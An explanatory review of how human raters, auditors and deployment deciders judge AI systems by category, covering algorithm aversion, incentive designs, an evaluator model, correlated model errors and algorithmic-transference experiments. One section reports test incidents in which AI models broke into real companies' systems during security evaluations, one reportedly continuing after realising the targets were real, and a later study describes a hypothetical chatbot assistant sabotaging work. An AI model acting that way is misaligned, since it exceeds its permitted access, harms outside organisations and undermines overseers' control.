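# Biases of human raters and auditors who evaluate AI systems, and how incentives affect them

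## Who evaluates AI systems, and what does it mean to judge one by its category?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, rank job applications, read medical scans and do other work that people used to do. Automated tests can partly judge how well they do it, but developers still pay people to compare answers, companies and regulators commission outside examinations, and managers approve purchases. Psychologists and economists study how such judgements go wrong. One suspicion is that evaluators respond less to the system itself than to the category they put it in, such as "an AI", "a Chinese model" or "a product of that company". Researchers also study whether evaluators judge better when their pay depends on being right, or when they are held accountable for their verdicts. Most participants in this research are members of the public or crowd workers (people who do small online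 tasks for money), so it is often uncertain how well the findings apply to professionals.

### Raters, auditors and deployment deciders

A rater scores or compares an AI system's outputs. For example, she might read two chatbot answers about mixing painkillers with blood-pressure tablets and mark the better one. The developer collects many such choices, called preference data, and trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. One careless choice does little harm, but if raters keep making the same mistake, training builds it into the model and it appears in answers no rater saw.

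An auditor is a person or firm that examines a system for errors, harms or breaches of a standard and reports a finding. For example, an auditor could test a program that ranks job applicants by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, then report whether the rankings differ too. If the auditor misses a fault, employers rely on a clean report and the harm falls on rejected applicants. If the auditor reports a fault that doesn't exist, the developer loses sales, and employers may be left with an older, worse selection method that nobody audits.

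A deployment decider chooses whether and where an organisation uses a system. For example, a head of radiology may decide whether a program can sort chest X-rays by urgency. Patients suffer if she approves a bad program, because urgent cases wait, but they also suffer if she rejects a good one. The second mistake is harder to discover because the hospital has no record of what the program would have caught.

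McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) note in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* that new AI systems depend on people for auditing, oversight and reward, among other things, and that public reluctance to deal with AI makes all of these harder to get.

### From the category to the particular case

A category-based judgement is based on the group a system belongs to, as when an auditor marks down a translation because they think machine translation is clumsy. If the auditor instead checks the sentences against the original, the judgement is individuated, meaning it is based on evidence about the particular system or output.

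The distinction comes from research on how people judge other people. In *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, Fiske and Neuberg (1990) placed impressions on a continuum according to how much the perceiver uses the other person's own attributes, rather than dividing them between separate modes of thinking.

The perceiver first places the target in a category, almost instantly, based on whatever stands out, and this brings up the feelings and expectations she associates with that category. If the target does not matter to her, she stops there. If it does, and she has time and attention to spare, she looks at further attributes and first tries to fit them into the category she already has. Only if they fit badly does she go further. She may then form a subcategory, compare the target with a single case she knows, or move it to another category.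 If nothing fits, she combines the attributes piece by piece, treating the original category as just one of them.

Suppose the head of radiology thinks AI products are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable on the ward. She learns nothing from a good demonstration because she already expects one. Six months of error rates from a comparable hospital don't fit her view of the category, so she may begin to judge this program by its own record if she has time to read them.

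The evidence for this sequence is weaker than its long use in textbooks suggests. In *Re-examining dominance of categories in impression formation*, Monroe, Koenig and colleagues (2018) tested two of the model's premises: that category information generally outweighs other information, and that the fit between attributes and category largely determines how much each counts. Using written descriptions, alone and with photographs, they found no support for either premise, and many of their effects ran against the model's predictions. Much of the sequence depends on those two premises. The continuum is still a good way to describe how much of a judgement rests on the group and how much on the case, but the claim that evaluators of AI begin with the category and leave it only under pressure needs its own evidence.

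A theory about judging people probably also applies in part to software, since people categorise many things besides each other. *Social and non-social categorisation in investment decisions and learning* gives the example of a buyer who believes that one artist's paintings are worth more than another's and invests accordingly, although a particular painting by the second artist may be worth more than one by the first. People also treat AI systems a little like people. In three small studies with 30 participants each, McKee and colleagues compared AI systems such as virtual assistants with ordinary tools that had similar uses. Participants ascribed more intention to the AI systems and were more willing to be polite to them, but reported no more gratitude.

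### The categories people apply to AI

"AI" itself is the broadest category. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), mean trust was 3.69 under a human source label and 2.93 under an AI label. It was 2.83 in a control group, so the gap comes more from the human label raising trust than from the AI label lowering it. The category can also affect what people do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although both do better if both cooperate. Participants cooperated more with bots than with human partners until they learned that they were playing against bots.

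That category contains narrower ones, such as systems from a particular developer or country. McKee and colleagues suggest that a system may gain status from the company behind it, and that a shared nationality may make it seem warmer, but they left both ideas for others to test. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) examines country of origin using large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. A foreign label lowered participants' human-like trust in the model, but not their trust in how well it worked. The label also did not significantly change how far the conversation shifted their opinions.

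The last category is the persona, meaning the name, voice, face or gender that a designer gives a system. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) ran two experiments with 2,505 participants in all for *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*. In the first, 1,157 people solved a visual puzzle in groups, and an "AI manager" then named the best player, who received a bonus. The experimenters described the manager in words as female, male or neither, and as highly competent or less so. The described gender made no detectable difference to any of six ratings, including fairness, trust and competence. In the second, participants saw a face instead of a description, and they judged feminine-looking managers more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, mostly when the decision had gone in the participant's favour.

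In the first experiment, winning affected the ratings more than gender or the description of the manager's competence did. Participants whom the manager had picked rated it higher on all six scales, although the software picked winners at random and the result therefore carried no information about the manager. Evaluators can look beyond a system's category and still judge it by something irrelevant.

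### What people believe about AI as a group

Research on social perception describes impressions along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth covers friendliness and trustworthiness, or roughly whether the other party means well, and competence is the ability to carry out what it intends. McKee and colleagues looked for both in nine studies with 3,300 online participants, mostly on systems that predate today's chatbots, such as Siri, film recommendations and the Go program AlphaGo. The 154 people who rated such systems on five-point scales judged them more competent than warm on average.

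Scores varied by type of system. Game-playing systems scored 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth, virtual assistants 3.68 and 3.11, and recommender systems 3.27 and 2.70. This suggests that participants did not apply a single stereotype of "AI" to every system. Two beliefs explained part of the variation. People rated a system as warmer when they thought its interests matched those of its users, and as more competent when they thought it acted without human direction. The second belief should concern anyone who hires evaluators, because a system can act without human direction and still perform badly.

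In the last of the nine studies, 1,040 participants played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with an AI co-player. Each side received 10 tokens and chose how many to give away, and every token given was worth five to the recipient. A player thus ended a round with

10 − (tokens given) + 5 × (tokens received),

and each token paid one cent. The experimenters had trained some co-players to share generously and others to share little. They also told participants about the co-player's goals, so that there was something to go on from the start. In the first round, differences between co-players in this respect accounted for about 9% of the variation in warmth ratings. After two rounds of play the figure was about 31%. That looks like movement along Fiske and Neuberg's continuum, as participants came to rely more on how this particular co-player behaved, and it took only two rounds. The conditions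 were favourable, however: the behaviour was easy to see and it bore directly on the participant's earnings. Few raters or auditors have it so easy.

A newer study, *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), found warmer views of AI. The researchers asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and gathered about 11,800 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. They used a language model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers, then measured how close it was to words for warmth or coldness, and for competence or incompetence. Of the 20 most common types of metaphor, 19 were both warm and competent on average. The exception, "thief", was competent but cold. Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%.

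These scores are rough. The method classed "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, which no human reader would. Such errors may cancel out over thousands of answers, so the trend deserves more confidence than any single score, but the results do not correspond to McKee's five-point ratings and cannot show by themselves that the public changed its mind between the two studies. Impressions of individual products can also differ greatly from the impression of the group. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a language model's warmth and competence, and participants' ratings changed accordingly. Raising its competence from the lowest level also raised its perceived warmth, so even when people judge an individual system, their impression of one quality can affect their impression of another.

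### Too harsh and too lenient

Three terms describe how people respond to the advice and output of such systems. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is as good or better. The term goes back to experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarises them as showing that people punished algorithms for errors they forgave in humans. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, in which people follow the same advice more readily when they believe it comes from an algorithm. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Appreciation can lead to over-reliance, but someone who prefers an algorithm's advice makes no mistake when the advice is good.

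*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reviews findings that range from aversion to appreciation, depending on the setting, and notes that people's willingness to take AI advice varies with the subject. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the field concerned. If so, experiments on the public may understate how harshly radiologists or lawyers judge systems in their own specialties.

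The same belief about a category of AI systems can make an auditor too harsh on one system and too lenient on another. If she assumes that legal chatbots get about 80% of questions right and looks no further, she will underrate one that gets 95% right and overrate one that gets 60%, even if her belief is accurate for the group as a whole. The more alike she believes such systems to be, the less reason she has to check each one.

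Leniency may be the easier of the two to overlook because it does not look like prejudice. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 63.5% of participants agreed that current AI agents (systems that converse with people or act for them) have social intelligence, which researchers often treat as a long-term goal. A rater who shares that belief may judge an answer to be tactful when it is not.

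### Three things called incentives

Proposals to improve evaluation often speak of "incentives" as if they were one thing, but the word covers at least three different arrangements.

Pay for accuracy, or an accuracy incentive, is a reward that depends on how close a judgement comes to the correct answer. A developer might pay raters an extra ten cents whenever their choice matches that of a panel of specialists. This requires ground truth, an independently established correct answer, but nobody has one for many of the questions that raters and auditors face.

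Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to someone else, as when an auditor knows that a regulator's engineers will question her about her report. It works even when there is no ground truth to check the judgement against. But an evaluator who can guess what her audience wants to hear may prepare a defence of that view instead of examining the system more closely.

When a developer selects and pays its own auditor, and can choose another next year, the auditor has a reason to report few problems even if she sees every fault. This incentive affects what she reports, whereas accountability and pay for accuracy mainly affect how carefully a person looks. A small accuracy bonus would therefore have little effect on an auditor who knows the right answer but risks losing a client by giving it, and independent pay would not correct an auditor who honestly believes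 that all legal chatbots are alike.

Payment alone is none of these. Han and colleagues paid every participant £1.50, plus 50 pence to the player the manager picked, and McKee and colleagues paid participants for each token in their game, but neither experiment paid participants more for rating the system correctly.

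## When is judging an AI system by its category a mistake?

When evaluators cannot tell how good a piece of work is, they have reason to consider where it came from. If machine translations of contracts usually contain more errors than human ones, a manager who cannot read German is right to be warier of a machine translation into German. She is mistaken if her belief about machine translation is false, or if she marks the text down simply because she dislikes machines. These cases look much the same to an observer, and economists have built a model to distinguish them.

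### A model of the evaluator

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) adapts a model from *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, 2019), a study of how people evaluate women's and men's work. In the model, an evaluator approves or rejects a piece of work, knowing whether a human (H) or an algorithm (A) produced it. She cannot observe its true quality. She starts from the average quality she expects of the group, μH for humans or μA for algorithms. Then she examines the work and forms an impression of its quality, the signal s, which equals the true quality plus random error.

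The weight of each depends on its precision, which is one divided by the variance. τq is the precision of her starting belief, and it is high if she thinks that work from the same group varies little in quality. τη is the precision of the signal, and it is high if the work is easy to check. Her expectation is the weighted average

expected quality = (τq × μ + τη × s) / (τq + τη),

where μ stands for μH or μA, depending on the source. The last two symbols, cH and cA, are her distaste for approving human and algorithmic work, measured in units of quality. A negative value means that she likes approving it. She approves the work if its expected quality is at least as large as her distaste.

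Now suppose that a human and an AI system produce work that looks equally good, so that s is the same for both. The signal cancels out, and the human work has an advantage of

[τq / (τq + τη)] × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH).

An evaluator shows belief-based partiality when they favour a group because they believe its members perform better on average. Preference-based partiality comes from liking or disliking the group, regardless of how its members perform.

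Suppose evaluators expect human work to score 7 and AI work to score 5. If the evidence about a piece of work is as precise as that belief about its group, the belief gets half the weight and creates a gap of 1 point between human and AI work of the same quality. If the work is easier to check and the evidence is three times as precise as the belief, the belief gets a quarter of the weight and the gap falls to 0.5. A dislike of AI that adds 0.3 to the gap adds the same amount in both cases, so the total falls from 1.3 to 0.8, and even perfect evidence would not bring it below 0.3. This suggests testing whether the gap shrinks when evaluators can see quality more clearly. If it does, beliefs caused at least part of it.

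Antoniou defines algorithm aversion as a difference in votes, but the formula gives a difference in expected payoff. Antoniou derives it by assuming that the evaluator approves both pieces of work, in which case her votes don't differ. A payoff gap changes a vote only if it puts one piece above her approval threshold and the other below it. Suppose that τη is 1, and that she has no dislike of AI and approves anything she expects to be worth 6 or more. If both pieces look like a 6, she expects 6.5 from the human and 5.5 from the AI system, and approves only the human's. If both look like a 9, she expects 8 from the human and 7 from the AI system, and approves both. An experiment that counts votes can therefore miss a real payoff gap if most of the work is clearly good or clearly bad.

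### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

Belief-based partiality is not necessarily an error. If AI work averages 5, an evaluator who expects 5.5 from a piece that looks like a 6 will be right on average, while one who takes every piece at face value will make larger errors. But an unusually good system will still be underrated because of other systems' records unless the evaluator looks more closely.

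If AI work also averages 7, the belief is wrong, and she underrates AI work by 1 point on average when τη is 1 and by half a point when τη is 3.

She can also know the average but be wrong about the spread. One cause is perceived homogeneity, the belief that members of a group closely resemble one another. Suppose that τq should be 1, but she believes AI systems are so alike that she acts as if it were 3. With τη at 1, she expects 6 from a system whose work looks like a 9, when she should expect 7. She may also apply an accurate average to the wrong group. Developers probably submit their better products for audit, so an auditor who knows the average for all legal chatbots may be too pessimistic about the ones she receives.

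These errors can also mislead researchers. Economists usually divide discrimination into taste-based and belief-based kinds, and Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that inaccurate beliefs create an identification problem. If human and AI work are equally good and a researcher assumes that evaluators know this, she will attribute the whole gap in their ratings to dislike of AI. She may then try to make evaluators like AI more, when showing them the error rates would have been enough.

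Varying the track record is one way to separate the causes. In a field experiment, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg posted content on a large online platform from accounts that differed in gender and in past evaluations. Users rated women's posts lower when the accounts had no history, but favoured them after a run of positive evaluations. The researchers take this reversal as a sign of biased beliefs. A user who thinks that earlier evaluators were too hard on women will conclude that a woman with a good record must be especially good. Plain dislike would be unlikely to turn into favour. A similar experiment could give AI systems and human experts matching records and see whether the gap closes, persists or reverses.

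### What pay for accuracy could change

Antoniou's model has no term for pay, so the following example extends the model and is not a result from the paper. If an employer starts paying raters for correct verdicts, they have more reason to look up a chatbot's citations instead of skimming its answer. If this raises τη from 1 to 3, the belief gap falls from 1 to 0.5. The effect depends on whether effort improves the signal, which it doesn't when, for example, a rater who can't read German rereads a German contract.

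Higher stakes also reduce the effect of a rater's dislike. Let k be the value to her of one unit of quality, and let c be the strength of her dislike, measured on the same scale as k. She approves if k times the expected quality is at least c, so her dislike offsets c/k units of quality. If a bonus triples k, a dislike that offset 0.3 units of quality now offsets 0.1.

Neither change corrects a rater's wrong belief about the group's average. If she believes that AI work averages 5 when it averages 7, reading more carefully will make her errors smaller, but she will still expect the next system's work to rate a 5. She needs someone to tell her how good the work turned out to be. Careful reading might also give her some feedback, if she notices that the work keeps exceeding her expectations, but the model treats her belief about the group as fixed.

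Paying raters for accuracy also rewards them for using accurate beliefs about categories. If information about an individual system is poor and the category averages really differ, a rater who wants the bonus should rely on the category. A rating gap between categories that remains when raters are paid for accuracy is therefore not proof of prejudice. Studies that assign payment at random can test how raters respond in practice.

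### A test with economists and chatbots

Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 on 349 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each judged whether five multiple-choice answers to economic questions were correct. Some participants received "objective" questions with a mathematical answer, while others received "subjective" ones that called for judgement, such as whether limiting rents would ease a city's housing crisis. A 70% consensus among academic economists determined the correct answers.

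Antoniou told some participants that the answers came from academic economists, told others that they came from AI chatbots, and told a control group nothing about the source. For each set of questions, everyone saw the same answers, three right and two wrong. Participants earned £1.50 plus £0.50 for each correct evaluation and received no feedback until the end.

The source made no detectable difference. Antoniou counted net votes, the number of answers a participant judged correct minus the number judged incorrect. Economists received 0.26 more net votes than chatbots on the subjective questions (standard error 0.33) and 0.12 fewer on the objective questions (standard error 0.38).

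This is weaker evidence against algorithm aversion than it sounds, because the study was small. On the objective questions, 69 people saw the economist label, 68 saw the chatbot label, and 38 were in the control group. On the subjective questions, the numbers were 67, 68 and 39. Antoniou calculated that the study had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect.

The two sources did pass an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, but the test treated any difference under 1.5 net votes as negligible. Antoniou equates this margin with one or two extra answers judged correct, but changing one verdict moves net votes by two, so the margin is three-quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points in the approval rate. That is still a wide margin, since an employer would hardly ignore raters approving 60% of human answers but only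 45% of identical AI answers.

The estimates are more informative than the margin. The standard error for the subjective questions implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 net votes in the chatbots' favour to 0.9 in the economists' favour. A bias of nine percentage points against chatbots would fall within that interval.

The two sets of questions also seem not to have worked as intended. Antoniou expected objective questions to be easier to check, so that beliefs about the source would matter less. But among participants who saw a source label, those with objective questions judged only about 2.3 of the five answers correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected by chance, while those with subjective questions judged about 3.5 correctly. The objective questions apparently gave people less useful information for judging the answers, so according to the model they should have relied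 more on the source.

On the objective questions, the economist label raised net votes by 1.04 compared with no label, and the chatbot label raised them by 1.16. The simplest explanation is that participants expected both sources to be fairly good at economics, and about equally so. Antoniou notes that the result may depend on what people think of economists and may not extend to other experts.

Some participants may have missed the label. Antoniou excluded 58 people who could not say afterwards who had provided the answers, and the result stayed much the same. Under the model, a liking for chatbots could also cancel out a low opinion of their ability. Antoniou looked for this in two subjective questions where more than 70% of participants approved the answer, and found no significant gap there either.

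Every participant received the same accuracy bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus reduced a bias that would otherwise have appeared. The participants were also members of the public judging short answers, which is different from a professional auditor's work.

### From one system's failure to another's

Evaluators often have evidence about one system and must judge another. Suppose that an auditor expects systems A and B each to score 80 on a safety test, and A scores 50. If she thinks that B's result is as uncertain as A's was, she should revise her expectation for B to

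80 + r × (50 − 80),

where r is the correlation she believes to hold between the two systems' results. At a correlation of 0.8 she now expects B to score 56, and at 0.3 she expects 71. Researchers call it algorithmic transference when people carry one system's failure over to others. It is a mistake only if the auditor overestimates the correlation. If she underestimates it, she ignores a warning.

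*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, other recorded characteristics being equal. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

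That measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not tell the auditor how often B fails where A failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between language models' errors when judging which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With error rates of about 8%, this implies that when one model was wrong, a given other model was wrong on the same pair roughly 60% of the time.

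The developer's name again mattered little. Among the leading models, the average correlation in errors was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Between the leading models and smaller open-weight ones, which anyone can download, it was only 0.07. The researchers could not explain why the leading models erred together.

The answer also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so an auditor who expects models to differ as much as human experts do may revise their judgments too little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found an error correlation of about 0.59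 between different models on the main set of questions. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes, though it compared very few models.

An auditor who finds that one leading model fails on a certain kind of question has good reason to try the same questions on its rivals, whoever made them. She has less reason to avoid the same developer's other products, and very little reason to draw conclusions about AI in general. Asking several models to check each other also helps less than she might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models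 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The auditor cannot directly substitute these correlations for r in the calculation, because they describe errors on individual questions. Two models may get the same hard questions wrong while one of them misses far more in total. A correlation in exam answers also does not show that two models will both leak patient data.

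### Four developers and one faulty test

Systems can also appear to share a flaw because they took the same test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed one password and found other credentials in public online repositories. An evaluator might well conclude from these disclosures that leading models break into systems when they get the chance, and expect the same of a fifth developer's model.

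But one contractor, Irregular, had run these tests for all four developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that internet access was enabled unintentionally and that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain. OpenAI describes the same two faults and adds that the test instructions told its models they had no internet access. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any specific model, because the real site had weak security and most leading models could have exploited it.

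The four disclosures are therefore much weaker evidence about leading models in general than four independent tests would be. If the set-up caused the break-ins, they should stop once a contractor closes the internet connection and checks the names. If the models share a tendency to go beyond their task, they should also do so in other tests.

Irregular has an interest in treating the matter as one narrow fault, and its account leaves some questions open. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular concentrates on the clash of names, but Anthropic disclosed three incidents, including one in which a model scanned thousands of targets before breaking into a real company.

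The models also seem to have behaved differently once they were online. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, while ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Claude continued after realising it had reached real companies. Google is describing its own model, and the situations may not have been comparable. Still, an evaluator can learn more from such differences than from the number of developers involved. She would need the rate for each model under the same conditions, but Irregular gives only an overall figure.

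### Beliefs that go out of date

A belief about a group can be accurate when someone forms it and badly wrong a few months later. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. Around the start of June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a record score of 1.5%. An evaluator who concluded then that AI systems could not cope with unfamiliar games of this kind was right, and would have gained little by testing each system.

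The record rose to 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%. By then, an evaluator who had last checked the record in June would have underestimated it by about 60 percentage points.

Such a comparison works only if the harness stays the same. The harness is the software through which a model sees the game, makes moves and keeps notes. The 62.7% figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, features that OpenAI designed for it.

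The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared with that 99.9%, came from a different harness, the Standard one, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol's results improved when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation.

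Even on one harness, the scores are not fully comparable. ARC Prize changed its standard instructions to the models around the time of the June result and did not retest six earlier models. Claude Opus 5 ran at its "high" reasoning setting, while Astra scored 62.7% at "max". Astra scored 54.8% at "high", so the rise is large at either setting. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much real-world work, so the new scores do not justify an equally sweeping belief that AI can now handle anything unfamiliar.

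The spread between systems widened as the average rose. When the best score was 1.5%, every tested system was close to zero, and an evaluator needed to know little more than the category to judge any of them. By September, two models from the same developer scored 7.8% and 62.7% on the same harness. In the evaluator model, μA had risen and τq had fallen, so an evaluator who updated only μA would still misjudge both.

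## Do people hold one AI system's failure against the others?

Psychologists have tested whether people generalize from one AI system's failure to other systems more readily than from one person's failure to other people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments, 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants.

### A benefits error in another state

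In Study 1a, 205 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read an adapted news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had reduced her hours, others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), and the second group rated the same for a person. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

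In Study 1b, 300 people who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity read a story about errors in Britain's Universal Credit payments. On average, they gave an algorithm in Arkansas a rating of 4.81 and a person there 4.30. In Study 1c, 202 people who had trained or worked in computing or high technology read about false accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan. Their average ratings were 5.30 for an algorithm and 4.78 for a person, so a technical background did not remove the gap.

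The gap in each study was modest, at about half a point or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. If you picked one participant at random from each condition, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Participants who had read about a person's failure also expected the next person to make mistakes, and their average ratings were above the scale's midpoint in all three studies.

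In three further studies, participants who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to use such a service themselves than those who had read about a person's. On a scale where 7 means unlikely to apply, they scored 3.15 against 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 against 2.93 for family income support (among parents and expectant parents), and 4.36 against 3.56 for submitting a consumer complaint. The error rate they expected accounted for only 24–30% of this extra reluctance. Some people may also not want an algorithm to decide whether they get money, however accurate it is.

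### Do people think algorithms are all alike?

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived homogeneity, since people tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own. When the researchers asked 300 people how much an algorithm or a person belonged to their own group, algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and people averaged 5.34. Someone who thinks all algorithms are much the same will treat one algorithm's failure as evidence of how the others perform.

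Study 2 measured this belief in 502 participants. They read that Michigan's algorithm (or employee) had got most unemployment benefits wrong, and rated the likelihood of errors in Arkansas at 5.44 for an algorithm and 4.77 for a person. They then rated how similar the algorithms or people doing such work were to one another, at 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by a third variable, and attributed 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in the error ratings to perceived similarity. The remaining 0.19 could have been due to chance.

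The same study tested two other explanations for the gap. Participants took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms and got about ten right on average, but the gap was no smaller among those who scored higher. The gap also didn't depend on whether participants thought the failure came from within the algorithm or person or from outside causes.

A mediation analysis cannot show that perceived similarity caused the gap. Participants answered the similarity questions after predicting the second failure, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify their predictions. A general distrust of algorithms could also have raised both answers.

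Study 3 is better evidence because the researchers tried to change the belief that algorithms are alike. Some of the 403 participants read a passage explaining that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Without the passage, the averages were 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. A matching passage about people had no effect, presumably because participants already knew that people differ.

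However, the passage said outright that one algorithm was a poor guide to another, and participants then had to judge one from another, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a separate check with 200 people, the passage cut perceived similarity from 5.34 to 2.63, far below the 4.46 that people received in Study 2. Yet participants did not expect less trouble from the second algorithm than from the second person, as they might have if only similarity mattered. Perhaps they had stopped generalizing from the first case and simply expected benefits offices to make mistakes, or perhaps something besides similarity kept the algorithm's rating up.

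Study 4 gives some reason to suspect that dislike of technology contributed to the gap. Among its 400 participants, the gap was reliable only in those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology. The average score was 3.4, so many participants scored below 3.2. However, people who are uneasy with technology may also know less about how systems differ, which could also explain the result.

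Study 5 tested human oversight with 304 participants, who rated the risk of error in Ohio after a failure in Michigan. They rated it 5.39 for an algorithm that decided alone, 4.60 for a person, and 4.30 for an algorithm that made the first calculation but left the final decision to a person. The researchers conclude that human oversight stops people from seeing the system as an outsider. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which would lower the rating even if they believed that all algorithms were identical.

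### The missing baseline

Everyone in these studies read about a failure before giving ratings, so the gap has two possible explanations. Participants may have generalized more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, or they may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes all along. Study 1b would have produced the same results if people already rated algorithms at 4.8 and caseworkers at 4.3 before reading the news story, and it changed nothing.

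Longoni and colleagues tried to deal with this in some studies by telling participants that 35–40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate on average. But because that figure covered benefit calculations in general, a participant could still believe that algorithms did worse than average and people did better. Study 3 deals with the problem better, because someone who only expected algorithms to be bad at the job would have little reason to change her rating on learning that the algorithms differ from one another. She might, however, if the mention of specialist contractors made the algorithms sound better.

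The human version of the stories is also odd, because one employee cannot work out a whole state's benefits. If he gets most of his cases wrong, he may just be careless. But a state that uses a faulty algorithm to make its decisions has failed to test what it bought, and a reader could reasonably suspect other states of the same failure. The ratings would then partly reflect readers' opinions of governments.

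A further study of 299 people is some evidence against this. It added a condition in which a brand had made the errors. Participants rated the likelihood of failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand, so they did not generalise especially strongly from an organisation's failure. But they mostly attributed the brand's errors to people's decisions, so the comparison does not cover an organisation that bought bad software.

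### When an assistant does wrong on purpose

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the missing baseline, though it studied wrongdoing instead of mistakes. The paper uses the term "moral spillover" for when people's moral view of one individual carries over to others. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble for the disruption. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software for its work. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave immorally, and how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to do so.

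The sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Manoli and colleagues therefore report no asymmetry, which is a fair reading of the test but does not establish that the two spillovers were equal.

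In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal and described as either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant". This time participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. When the AI Ezal misbehaved, the rating of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61. When the human Ezal misbehaved, the rating of humans rose from 4.05 to 4.15, which could easily be chance. The sabotage also made participants feel that AIs deserved less moral concern, with no detectable change for humans.

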